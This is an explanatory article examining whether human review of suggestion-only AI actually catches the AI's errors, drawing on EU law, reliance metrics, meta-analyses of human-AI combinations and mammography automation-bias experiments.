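# Whether suggestion-only AI leaves human decisions independent

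## What it means for a person to screen an AI's suggestions

Suggestion-only AI, or advisory AI, is software that gives a person a recommendation, a score or a draft and leaves the decision to that person, so a person takes the last step before anything happens in the world. Examples include a program that marks a suspicious patch on an X-ray for a radiologist to judge and a chatbot that answers a question about a rash. A program that blocks a bank card by itself is not suggestion-only.

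The case for treating such systems as fairly safe rests largely on that last step. The reasoning is that any model makes errors, but a wrong suggestion harms nobody until someone acts on it, and that person has training, other evidence and the power to refuse. The model's errors should therefore matter less than if it acted alone. A person screens an error when they receive a wrong suggestion and still make the right decision. Researchers call this person the human in the loop, and *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) quotes a common description of the role as the "last line of defense against AI failures". The paper points out that this description assumes people can correct a failure when it occurs.

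### Where the claim comes from

Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, described an early general version of suggestion-only AI in 2012, in a dispute about how to build very capable AI safely. He divided a program's work into two steps. The program first calculates which action would score best on some measure. Then an "agent" carries out the action, while a "tool" shows it to a person, along with its likely consequences, to use or discard. A route planner is the standard example of a tool, since a driver who dislikes the route can ask for another. Karnofsky thought that nearly all software could be built as tools, and that a very powerful tool would be far safer than a very powerful agent.

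Eliezer Yudkowsky answered that showing a person an AI's suggestion does little good if the person can't judge it. A chess engine, for example, chooses a move by searching billions of positions, which no person could check. Asking the program for an understandable plan doesn't remove the difficulty, because the program must then choose among possible explanations, and someone has to specify what effect on the reader makes an explanation good. Drivers can judge a route through their own town because they know it, but plenty of advice concerns matters that the person doesn't know as well.

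In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor treat AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control. They predict that human control will stay central to how organisations deploy AI, but they regard human review of every AI decision as an extreme form of oversight with a very limited role. They argue that such review uses up the gains from automation, so in most settings it either becomes a "rubber stamp" or loses out to a less safe arrangement. They put more weight on audits, monitoring that brings in a person when a system behaves unexpectedly, and designs that let people reverse an action.

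Their earlier essay, *AI safety is not a model property*, makes the related argument that a model's safety depends largely on where and how people deploy it, so most safety questions can't be answered by looking at the model alone. The essay is mainly about deliberate misuse. Narayanan and Kapoor place over-reliance on flawed legal or medical advice outside its scope, and add that studying the models does make sense for those harms. Context can also affect how harmful bad advice is, since the same wrong answer about a drug dose is more dangerous for a worried parent than for a pharmacist. But neither essay supports the stronger claim that an advisory model's error rate becomes secondary because a person makes the choice. Institutions come closer to that claim when they install a human reviewer and consider the risk dealt with.

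### The claim in European law

The most prominent example is Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act of 2024, which requires human oversight of the systems that the Act classes as high-risk. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, read the requirement as a way to reduce the risks that remain after technical safeguards. But the article also includes a reason to doubt this human check. Companies that provide a high-risk system must supply it in a form that enables overseers to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The official text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, calls this tendency automation bias, which means favouring a machine's suggestion over other evidence, including one's own judgment. The text mentions in particular systems that provide recommendations for people to decide on.

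Awareness of automation bias is a weak remedy for it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, finds that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a warning in the manual does not help a clerk whose employer allows forty seconds per file. Article 14 is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd against a watchlist. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions in policing, migration, border control and asylum.

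These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending regulation, postponed them on the grounds that technical standards and national authorities were running late. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from 2 August 2028 to AI under the product legislation in Annex I. The duties will cover an Annex III system marketed before the new date only if someone substantially modifies it afterwards. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

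The EU Court of Justice had already gone further under data-protection law, which restricts decisions with serious effects on a person that rest solely on automated processing. In December 2023 it ruled on SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely a person is to repay (case C-634/21). SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a score and that the bank, which had refused the applicant a loan, made the decision. The Court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to enter into a contract. Otherwise there would have been a gap in protection, because the agency would not count as making the decision and the bank could not explain the score. The Court looked at how the bank used the score, so a banker's formal freedom to ignore it was not enough to avoid the restriction. The Court attached no figure to "strongly".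 Psychologists and computer scientists have several ways to put a number on reliance, though they measure different things.

### Two senses of independence

A person's decision can be independent of an AI's advice in two senses. It has causal independence if the person would have decided the same way without the advice. It has error independence if the person is no more likely to be wrong when the AI is wrong than when the AI is right.

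A radiologist who never opens the software's report has causal independence, yet may miss the same tumours as the software because they are too faint for either to detect. Another radiologist may change dozens of readings on the software's advice and still catch most of its mistakes. Causal independence in every case would make the advice useless, since it would never change a decision. Screening requires causal independence only in the cases where the advice is wrong, but the person does not know which cases those are.

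Independent errors make a second opinion worth having. If an AI is wrong on 10% of cases and a person on 20%, and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 2%. This calculation makes the person look like a strong last line of defence, but it assumes that someone can tell which of the two is right whenever they disagree, and that seeing the AI's suggestion doesn't change which cases the person gets wrong.

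### Measures of reliance

Schoeffer and colleagues define reliance as a behaviour, that of adhering to AI recommendations or overriding them. They distinguish it from trust, which is an attitude. For example, a clerk short of time may follow a system they distrust. Over-reliance means accepting a wrong suggestion, under-reliance means rejecting a correct one, and appropriate reliance means avoiding both. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance and found no settled set of measures, which is one reason results from different experiments are hard to compare.

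For numerical estimates a standard measure is the weight on advice. It needs an experiment in which the person makes a first estimate, sees the advice and then makes a final estimate:

weight on advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose a valuer puts a house at €400,000, sees an AI estimate of €500,000 and settles on €475,000. The valuer has moved €75,000 of the €100,000 gap, so the weight given to the advice is 0.75. A weight of 0 means the valuer ignored the advice, and a weight of 1 means the valuer adopted it fully. The weight is below 0 when people move away from the advice, above 1 when they overshoot it, and undefined when the advice equals the first estimate. It measures how far someone moved, but not whether the move made the estimate more accurate. In this example the weight is 0.75 whatever the house is worth, but the valuer's error shrinks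 from €90,000 to €15,000 if the true value is €490,000 and grows from €10,000 to €65,000 if it is €410,000.

Yes/no decisions need other measures, and two of them bear directly on screening:

pass-through rate = wrong suggestions that the final decision repeats / all wrong suggestions

advice-caused error = error rate with advice − error rate without advice, on the cases where the AI is wrong

The pass-through rate alone exaggerates the harm that advice does, because people would have got some of those cases wrong by themselves. Advice-caused error subtracts them, but it requires a comparison: a group that works without the AI, or the same people's answers before they saw the suggestion. (With more than two possible answers a person can also reject the AI's error and commit a different one. That counts towards advice-caused error but not towards pass-through.)

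How often people follow an AI's suggestions is, by itself, a poor guide to how well they screen them. Schoeffer and colleagues imagine ten yes/no cases with an AI that is right on seven. Someone who follows every suggestion scores 70%, and someone who overrides every suggestion scores 30%. A person who follows seven and overrides three scores 100% if those three are the AI's errors, but only 40% if they accept all three errors and override three correct suggestions. An experimenter who recorded only the rate of adherence would see 70% in either case.

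Their notation also yields a test of whether the person adds anything. Final accuracy is the share of cases with correct adherence plus the share with correct overriding. The AI's own accuracy is the share with correct adherence plus the share with wrong overriding, since the AI was right in both. Subtract one from the other, and correct adherence drops out:

final accuracy − AI accuracy = correct overriding − wrong overriding

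A person who screens an AI's suggestions improves on the AI only if their correct overrides outnumber their incorrect ones. The person and the AI together achieve augmentation if they do better than the person alone, and synergy if they also do better than the AI alone. On average, human-AI combinations do not achieve synergy.

All these numbers are affected by when people see the AI's advice. In a sequential protocol, people answer first and then see the advice, while in a concurrent protocol they see the case and the advice together. Raees and Papangelis counted 20 studies that used the sequential protocol and only four that used the concurrent one (some used both), and 20 of the 22 studies drew on novices. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no separate human judgment before the AI is involved. Much of the laboratory evidence on appropriate reliance therefore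 comes from novices who had already committed to an answer, which busy professionals have seldom done when the AI's output is already on the screen.

### One thousand cases

An invented example shows how the measures relate. An AI is wrong on 100 of 1,000 yes/no cases. People without the AI are wrong on 200 cases, including 20 of the 100 that the AI gets wrong. People who see the AI's suggestions are wrong on 55 of those 100 and on 45 of the other 900.

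| Errors | AI alone | People alone | People with advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 cases where the AI is wrong | 100 | 20 | 55 |
| 900 cases where the AI is right | 0 | 180 | 45 |
| All 1,000 cases | 100 | 200 | 100 |

The advice halves human errors to 100. This is augmentation but not synergy, because the AI alone would also have made 100 errors. People caught 45 of its mistakes but added 45 of their own by rejecting correct suggestions.

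People followed 55 of the 100 wrong suggestions, a pass-through rate of 55%. Whether human screening protected anyone depends on what it is compared with. If the AI had acted alone, all 100 errors would have gone through, so human screening reduced the effect of the AI's errors, as the claim predicts. But without the AI, people would have erred on only 20 of these cases. The advice therefore caused a net 35 wrong decisions, an advice-caused error of 35 percentage points. The figure is net because an odd suggestion may have made a few people look again and correct themselves, in which case the advice changed more than 35 decisions from right to wrong.

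People's errors are also no longer independent of the AI's. Without advice, people erred on 20% of cases whether the AI was right or wrong. With advice, they err on 55% of the cases where the AI is wrong and 5% of the cases where it is right. If the errors were still independent, both would be wrong in 2% of cases, or 20 in all. Instead, both are wrong in nearly three times as many.

The figures in the table are not evidence of carelessness. Suppose people decide alone first, then compare answers with the AI and find that they disagree on 260 cases. The person is right in 80 of these and the AI in 180, so even when a competent person reaches a different answer, the AI is right 69% of the time. People who knew only these rates, and couldn't tell which disagreements they were right about, would do best to accept the AI's answer every time. Their pass-through rate would be 100%, and they would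 make 100 errors in total. Someone who could judge every disagreement correctly would make only 20. The people in the table override 90 suggestions and are right in half of them, compared with the 31% they would get by overriding at every disagreement. They have real skill at spotting the AI's errors, but only enough to match its overall accuracy.

The table counts all errors equally. If a missed cancer does far more harm than a needless recall, screening out 45 errors while adding 45 others could be very good or very bad overall, depending on how many in each group were missed cancers.

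### Four routes for an error

A pass-through rate shows how many errors reached the final decision, but not how they got there. Suppose an AI wrongly advises a doctor to send home a patient with chest pain, and the doctor does so. This can happen in at least four ways, sometimes several at once.

The doctor may have anchored, meaning that the first value or option they saw pulled their later judgment toward it. An anchored doctor still examines the patient and weighs the signs, but starts from "low risk" and adjusts too little. Getting the doctor's own assessment before showing the AI's should weaken this pull, but Schoeffer and colleagues warn that people may then anchor on their own first guess instead. That would lower the pass-through rate and increase under-reliance.

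A doctor who defers adopts the AI's answer without judging its merits, perhaps from haste or from a belief that the system is usually better, so there is no assessment for the AI to distort. Experimenters can look for deference by measuring how long people spend on a case and whether they open the evidence. People tend to defer more to better systems. Schoeffer and colleagues cite experiments in which people over-relied on highly skilled AI and under-relied on weaker AI. Deference is sometimes reasonable, as the 260 disagreements suggest. Narayanan and Kapoor grant that in chess a human partner can hardly do better than defer to the machine.

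An AI that gives reasons can persuade by argument. Here the doctor does judge the merits, reads that the pain is muscular and the heart tracing normal, and finds the case convincing. To isolate this effect, an experimenter has to keep the suggestion fixed and vary the argument. A review that Schoeffer and colleagues cite found that explanations, which were supposed to help people catch errors, produced no significant gain in accuracy in most experiments. Several studies found that explanations moved people towards or away from the AI's answer whether or not it was correct. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not do meaningfully better than trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest, and they criticise tests in which subjects lose little or nothing by being persuaded. Even if they are right, this is little reassurance about advice, because a doctor who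 accepts a wrong diagnosis thinks it serves the patient and so has no self-interested reason to resist it.

Finally, the doctor may have been unable to check the suggestion, perhaps because the decisive blood test was not back or the judgment called for a specialist. According to Gaube and colleagues, detecting an error depends on whether the error is detectable, whether the overseer can recognise it, and whether the available interventions work. Warnings about automation bias change none of these conditions. Outcome feedback (telling the decision-maker the correct answer after each case) might over time teach a doctor where the system fails, but in much of medicine and law the correct answer arrives late or never.

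Comparing people's decisions with and without advice helps distinguish this last route from the others. In the 1,000 cases, people working alone were right on 80 of the 100 that the AI got wrong, so they were able to judge most of those cases correctly. But once the AI contradicted them, they may have had no way to know whether its answer reflected something they had missed.

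## The 2024 meta-analysis of human-AI combinations

A meta-analysis pools experiments on different people, AI systems and tasks to estimate an average effect and to find conditions that change it. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (2024), Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone started from 5,126 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023 and kept 74. These papers contained 106 experiments, which yielded 370 effect sizes because many experiments tested several versions of a system or scored performance in several ways.

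The meta-analysis included only peer-reviewed experiments that reported how well people did alone, how well the AI did alone and how well they did together. This rule excludes the many studies that don't report how well the AI did alone, as well as tasks that a person or an AI can't attempt alone.

Nearly all the evidence concerns suggestion-only AI. In more than 95% of the systems, people made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, recoded the same studies and found that people saw the AI's output while deciding in 236 of the 370 effect sizes and answered before seeing it in only 114. These conditions are closer to ordinary work than those in most studies of appropriate reliance.

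### Hedges' g and the main results

Some of these experiments scored accuracy, others the error in a price estimate or the quality of a text. To put them on one scale, Vaccaro and colleagues used Hedges' g, which expresses a difference in units of the spread between participants:

g ≈ (average score of the combination − average score of the baseline) / standard deviation of the scores

A correction then shrinks the result slightly when there are few participants. If scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.64 means the combination did 6.4 points better than the baseline, and a g of −0.23 means 2.3 points worse. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. The standard deviation differs from one experiment to the next, so nobody can convert the pooled g into a number of wrong decisions.

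The baseline is people alone for augmentation, and for synergy whichever of the two did better on average in that experiment.

| Comparison | Effect sizes | g | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Augmentation, all tasks | 370 | 0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| Synergy, all tasks | 370 | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| Synergy, decision tasks | 336 | −0.27 | −0.44 to −0.10 |
| Synergy, creation tasks | 34 | 0.19 | −0.09 to 0.48 |
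| Synergy, people better alone | 121 | 0.46 | 0.28 to 0.65 |
| Synergy, AI better alone | 249 | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |

AI advice improved people's performance by a medium to large amount, but on average the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone. In decision tasks, people chose among options or gave a number, while in creation tasks they produced open-ended work such as a text or an image. The gain over the better of the two on creation tasks was not distinguishable from zero, but the difference between the two kinds of task was statistically significant. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that creation tasks mix parts that people do well with routine filling-in that an AI does well. In most of the decision tasks, the person and the AI each made the whole decision.

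Synergy is a demanding test. For screening, comparing the combination with the AI alone is more relevant because it shows whether a human check removes more errors than it adds. Averaged over all tasks, this comparison gives a g of 0.30, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.62. Among the 315 effect sizes for accuracy on decision tasks, the combination, in which a person made the final decision, was more accurate than the AI alone in 165 and less accurate in 150.

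When people were better alone than the AI, the combination showed a gain of 0.46 over both, but when the AI was better alone, the combination showed a loss of 0.54 relative to the AI. Someone who settled every disagreement with the AI by tossing a coin would, on average, score halfway between their own accuracy and the AI's, so the gain requires some ability to tell good suggestions from bad ones. Vaccaro and colleagues propose that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. The loss could occur without any skill at spotting errors, since a coin-tosser would also fall short of a better AI. It could also occur if people had some skill, but too little to make up for the correct suggestions they rejected.

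### Hotel reviews and birds

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the split with two tasks from *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior* (Cabrera, Perer and Hong, 2023). Paid online workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, or sorted photographs of birds into ten species. On the reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55% and people with the AI 69%. On the birds, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 81% and people with the AI 90%.

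Each participant labelled 30 items, and Cabrera and colleagues set the AI's answers so that exactly eight were wrong. The percentages can therefore be converted into counts, using the rule that final accuracy minus AI accuracy equals correct overrides minus wrong overrides.

On the hotel reviews, the AI got 22 of 30 right, and people using it averaged 20.7. They therefore made 1.3 more wrong overrides than correct ones per person, but the scores don't show how many of the AI's errors they caught. They would score 69% whether they accepted all eight wrong suggestions and rejected 1.3 correct ones (a pass-through rate of 100%) or caught all eight errors and rejected 9.3 correct suggestions (a pass-through rate of 0%).

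The bird figures are more informative. People with the AI averaged 27 correct answers, five more than the AI alone, so they must have corrected at least five of its eight errors. They let through at most three, a pass-through rate of no more than 38%. If they corrected all eight, they also replaced three correct suggestions with wrong answers.

However, the bird result probably overstates what people can do with plain suggestions. Cabrera and colleagues compared people without the AI, people with its suggestions, and people who also saw warnings on ten items of the types where the AI was weak. For example, a warning might give the AI's accuracy on that type of item as only 20%. The 69% and 90% appear to come from the group with warnings. That group's gain over unaided people had a 95% interval of 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 points on birds, and the gaps in the figures above, 14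 and 9 points, are at or near the middle of those intervals. With suggestions alone, the gain over unaided people was not statistically significant on either task.

The warnings mattered most for two similar species of woodpecker, on which the AI got four pictures out of five wrong. People who saw only its suggestions did significantly worse on these pictures than people who worked without it, which is advice-caused error. People with the warning did about as well as those without the AI. On the hotel reviews the warnings brought no significant improvement on the items they described. Yet on a yes/no question, someone who learns that an AI is right 20% of the time can score 80% by always giving the opposite answer. (Each group had at most 25 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest effect.)

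### Why negative synergy is not a measure of pass-through

A person who accepts every suggestion matches the AI's score, so a person can do worse than the AI only by rejecting some correct advice. Accepting wrong advice adds to the loss indirectly, because the person then catches fewer errors to offset the wrong rejections. The average of −0.23 doesn't separate the effects of these two mistakes.

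Separating them requires a record of what people thought before they saw the advice. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) compiles such records from seven clinical datasets. In each, clinicians gave a diagnosis, saw the AI's diagnosis and then made a final decision. The AI was simulated in five datasets and real in the other two, which covered spine X-rays and colorectal lesions. The last two columns below are calculated from the counts Campagner and colleagues published.

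| Task | Clinicians alone | AI alone | Together | AI errors that became wrong decisions | Correct suggestions rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 34% | 20% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71% | 17% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 51% | 16% |
| Endoscopy, small-bowel lesions | 78% | 81% | 80% | 61% | 10% |
| Spine X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 14% | 11% |
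| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 37% | 10% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | 77% | 73% | 80% | 58% | 5% |

The last three tasks achieved synergy, and they are the only three on which clinicians were better than the AI alone, as expected from the meta-analysis. Pass-through does not follow this pattern. Radiologists reading knee scans caught 203 of the AI's 306 errors but were still less accurate than the AI, because they rejected 249 of its correct suggestions. Endoscopists examining colorectal lesions let through 58% of the AI's errors but achieved synergy, because they rejected few correct suggestions. A hospital that judged safety by synergy would prefer the colorectal arrangement, even though the AI's errors were more likely to lead to wrong diagnoses there.

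Campagner and colleagues attribute the four losses to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it. Their counts suggest a different cause, large-scale under-reliance on the AI. Clinicians in those four datasets gave up a right answer 14% of the time when the AI disagreed, but kept a wrong answer 66% of the time when the AI offered the right one. The procedure may have encouraged clinicians to anchor on their own first diagnosis, and a concurrent design might have produced more deference.

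The same records show how much of the pass-through would have happened without the advice. On the heart tracings, 71% of the AI's errors ended as wrong decisions, but clinicians had already been wrong on 67% of those cases before seeing the advice, so advice-caused error was about 4 percentage points. Across the seven datasets, it ranged from −8 to 10 points. A negative figure means that clinicians made fewer errors after seeing the wrong advice than before. The −8 comes from the spine X-rays, where the AI was wrong on only 64 cases.

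### Explanations, displayed confidence and outcome feedback

Vaccaro and colleagues found that neither explaining the AI's answer nor displaying its confidence significantly affected synergy. Average synergy was −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without them, and −0.12 with displayed confidence and −0.29 without it. They suggest that researchers focus less on these features and more on how to divide a task between the person and the AI. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a paper on human oversight of AI, cites earlier experiments in which confidence scores and explanations did not reliably help people judge when to rely on an AI, and sometimes increased over-reliance.

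Berger and colleagues argue that explanations look useless partly because most experiments gave people no chance to learn from them. Suppose an AI rates a loan applicant as risky and gives frequent job changes as the reason. The loan officer then knows what the AI relied on, but needs to see which applicants repaid to learn whether job changes are a good reason to refuse a loan. Only 10 of the 74 studies gave participants outcome feedback. The typical study was a single session with no practice, and the median number of cases was 30.

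In the August 2026 version of their re-analysis, the average for experiments with explanations but no outcome feedback was −0.31, with a 95% interval from −0.48 to −0.11. With both explanations and feedback, it was 0.30, but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48, so this is only a tendency towards gains. That average is also based on 24 effect sizes, compared with 148 for explanations alone. Feedback made no detectable difference in experiments without explanations.

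None of the ten studies compared the same task with and without feedback, so the pattern may reflect other differences between experiments. Berger and colleagues added the original meta-analysis's moderators to their model one at a time, and the direction of the effect stayed the same, which is some reassurance. They accept that only experiments that vary feedback directly could establish a causal effect. They also think the estimate could be too low, because most studies average results from early cases with those from later ones, when people have had time to learn.

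Even a confirmed effect on synergy would not show that feedback helps people catch the AI's errors. Feedback does that only if people learn which suggestions to doubt. In three datasets with case-by-case records, Berger and colleagues found that participants learned to align with an AI that was better than they were if the task contained informative cues. Someone who learns to follow a better AI more often will usually become more accurate, but may also let more of its errors through.

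### Whether people had enough information

A further objection is that participants in these experiments may not have had enough information to work out the best decision. In *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue that researchers can call a decision flawed only if participants had that information, including how the experimenter would score their answers and how the AI's suggestions related to the truth. Otherwise, a participant may make a sensible decision with the information available and still get a low score.

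In one of their examples, participants use an AI that predicts flight delays. They are told it is 80% accurate, but not how often flights are late. If the AI is equally accurate on late and on-time flights, its predictions of delay are right 80% of the time when half of all flights are late. When one flight in ten is late, 100 flights produce eight correct predictions of delay and 18 false alarms, so its predictions of delay are right only 31% of the time. Even a perfect reasoner couldn't tell which case applies without knowing how common delays are, so the experimenter has no grounds for calling a participant over-reliant.

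Hullman and colleagues checked 46 studies of AI-assisted decisions from an earlier survey. Of these, 39 drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 gave participants enough information in at least one condition. This sample differs from the one in the meta-analysis, but Berger and colleagues note that the criticism applies to some of the same studies.

The bird and hotel experiment has a related problem. Cabrera and colleagues told participants that the AI was 90% accurate, but it was right on 73% of the items they saw. Someone who believed the 90% figure and could identify fake reviews only slightly better than chance would have been reasonable to accept every suggestion, including the eight that were wrong.

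Even if the objection is right, the pooled averages still describe what happened. Hullman and colleagues accept that a randomised experiment can show that advice changed people's accuracy, whatever the participants knew. But the averages can't support the conclusion that participants were biased or careless. People can lack information outside the laboratory too. A doctor may know a manufacturer's overall accuracy figure but have no breakdown by type of patient, so poor screening of advice in the experiment may resemble poor screening of advice in the clinic.

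### How far the average applies

The results vary so much between experiments that the average is a poor guide to any particular workplace. Vaccaro and colleagues calculate that 97.7% of the variation in synergy reflects something other than sampling error. They estimate the variance of the true effects at 1.19, which means a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average loss. If the true effects follow a bell curve, roughly four in ten are positive. They attribute part of the variation to task type and relative skill, but concede that much remains unexplained.

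They also concede that the tasks and participants may not represent how people use AI at work. According to Berger and colleagues, all 370 effect sizes come from artificial laboratory or online settings where people did one task at a time. People could screen the AI's suggestions less well in a busy clinic, or better with training and real responsibility. The meta-analysis provides little evidence about which is more likely, though its average synergy was −0.23 for both experts and non-experts.

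Selective publication is a less serious worry for the main result. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that journals would be more likely to favour studies showing that humans and AI work well together, so the published research would understate any losses. Using statistical tests, they found no sign of publication bias in the synergy results, but they did find signs of it in the augmentation results, so the benefit of 0.64 may be too high.

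Many of the experiments also scored performance only by overall accuracy, which treats all errors alike. Vaccaro and colleagues accept that a human check may be worth keeping even where it lowers average accuracy, if people catch the rare errors that do the most damage. The pooled scores don't show which errors people caught, so testing this would require experiments that record it.

The remaining objection is that the AI in these experiments is old. Average synergy was −0.56 in papers from 2020, −0.47 in 2021, 0.01 in 2022 and 0.11 in 2023, and neither of the last two figures is distinguishable from zero. Vaccaro and colleagues read this as a possible sign of slow progress. They also recommended generative AI such as chatbots, which few of the experiments used, as a promising subject for research.

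The same three researchers have since tested whether the result holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Augmentation was 0.53 (interval 0.45 to 0.61). Synergy was −0.35 (interval −0.52 to −0.18), and it remained negative at −0.20 after they removed outlying experiments. The newer evidence does not show the improvement that seemed to be under way in 2022 and 2023. Explanations were associated with larger gains over people working alone, but studies with explanations may differ in other ways, so the researchers treat this as something to test in future experiments.

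The two analyses agree, which is strong evidence that the pattern extends beyond older AI, but the new one is not fully independent confirmation. It has the same authors and statistical model as the first, and AI agents searched for the papers, read them and extracted the figures. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage themselves, which they describe as a sanity check. A separate AI agent, built on a different company's model, agreed with 90% of the screening decisions it reviewed and found no incorrect averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in the 30 papers whose figures it checked.

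The experiments include a score for the AI working alone for only 171 of the 1,955 effect sizes, about 9%. For the rest, it is impossible to tell whether the people who made the final decision improved on the AI's suggestions or made them worse.

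## Radiologists reading mammograms with wrong suggestions

Experimenters can measure how often experts accept wrong suggestions by planting some among correct ones. Several teams have done this with mammograms, the breast X-rays used to screen women without symptoms for cancer. Software marks suspicious areas or proposes a rating, and a radiologist decides whether to recall the woman for further tests.

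### Twelve planted errors

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists rate 50 mammograms with the help of suggestions. The radiologists believed the suggestions came from an AI system, but the experimenters had chosen them. The first ten were all correct, which made the system seem reliable. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

Each suggestion was a category from BI-RADS, a standard scale that radiologists use to report breast images. *Incorrect AI Advice May Affect Accuracy of Mammogram Readings* (2023), a Breastcancer.org article, gives the categories as follows.

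| BI-RADS category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 0 | More images needed before rating |
| 1 | Nothing abnormal |
| 2 | Benign finding |
| 3 | Probably benign, but check again early |
| 4 | Suspicious, could be cancer |
| 5 | Probably cancer |
| 6 | A biopsy has already proved cancer |

Confusing category 1 with category 2 changes nothing for the woman, but confusing 3 with 4 can decide whether she has a biopsy. Dratsch and colleagues scored whether the radiologist chose the correct category, so their results don't show how often radiologists missed cancer.

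The experience figures below come from Diagnostic Imaging's *What a New Study Reveals About AI, Bias and Mammography Assessment*. The last column, calculated from the one before it, is an upper limit because some of the wrong ratings may have differed from the AI's.

| Radiologists | Average experience with mammograms | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Pass-through rate, at most |
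|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 5 months | 79.7% | 19.8% | 80% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 13 months | 81.3% | 24.8% | 75% |
| 5 very experienced | 130 months | 82.3% | 45.5% | 55% |

Experience made a large difference when the AI was wrong but almost none when it was right. Even the very experienced radiologists correctly rated only five or six of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions. The inexperienced group gave the AI's accuracy a median score of nine out of ten and their own skill two out of ten, according to Diagnostic Imaging. Someone with five months' practice who trusts the AI that much more than themselves has a reason to defer to it, particularly after ten good suggestions in a row.

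### How much of the fall the advice caused

Dratsch and colleagues did not have the radiologists read the mammograms without AI, so the fall from 82.3% to 45.5% can't be attributed entirely to the wrong suggestions. The very experienced group would probably have scored below 82.3% without the correct suggestions. The two percentages also come from different mammograms, and the 12 with wrong suggestions may have been harder.

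If these radiologists, working alone, would have rated 65% of both sets correctly, then correct suggestions raised their accuracy by about 17 percentage points and wrong ones lowered it by about 20. Wrong suggestions would then account for only about 20 points of the 37-point gap. If the radiologists would have rated only 45% of the 12 images correctly on their own, the wrong suggestions did no net harm. That seems unlikely, but the experiment can't exclude it.

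In *The impact of AI suggestions on radiologists' decisions* (Rezazade Mehrizi, Mol and colleagues, 2023), 92 radiologists rated both breasts on 15 mammograms. They could click a button to see an AI suggestion for each breast, and eight of the 30 suggestions were deliberately wrong. Radiologists who clicked were right 78% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 28% when it was wrong. When they didn't click, they were right 61% of the time, which provides a rough baseline. At face value, correct suggestions raised accuracy by 17 points and wrong ones lowered it by 33. But the radiologists chose when to look, and most of the correct ratings they gave without looking were for clearly normal or clearly abnormal breasts. The 61% may therefore be too high a baseline for the breasts with wrong suggestions.

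A small Italian experiment comes closer to isolating the effect. In *Evaluating Cognitive Biases in AI-Assisted Mammography Interpretation*, Pesapane, Latronico and colleagues had six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with AI, then with AI and heatmaps of the areas that had influenced its rating. They secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one category. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, radiologists who saw a shifted rating before giving their own followed it in 65 of 180 cases (36%). Those who gave their own first changed a correct rating to the AI's wrong one in 61 of 180 (34%).

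Pesapane's commentary for trainees, *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, recommends forming one's own reading before opening the AI's output, as the easiest protection against anchoring on it. His own experiment gives this little support, since the two rates are almost equal. Heatmaps looked more useful, cutting both rates to about 17%. However, radiologists used them only in the third session, after reading the images twice. Heatmaps also made no significant difference to errors in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues.

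### Cancers that the software left unmarked

In these experiments the AI proposed a rating for every image, so radiologists always had a suggestion to accept or reject. Screening software often marks only suspicious areas instead. If it misses a tumour, the radiologist may have no mark to question.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested this with ten readers from the British breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. They read 60 cases without AI, then the same 60 six weeks later with a commercial AI system, while cameras tracked their eyes. The set included 14 cancers that the AI missed and 14 healthy women on whose mammograms it marked something as suspicious.

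On the 14 missed cancers, median sensitivity (the share of cancers a reader detects) fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it, or from about ten cancers to five or six. Because the same people read the same images both times, the 32-point drop is a direct estimate of the error caused by the advice, which Dratsch and colleagues could not give. Every reader worked without AI first, so the order could have affected the result, but any memory of the images should have made the second reading easier.

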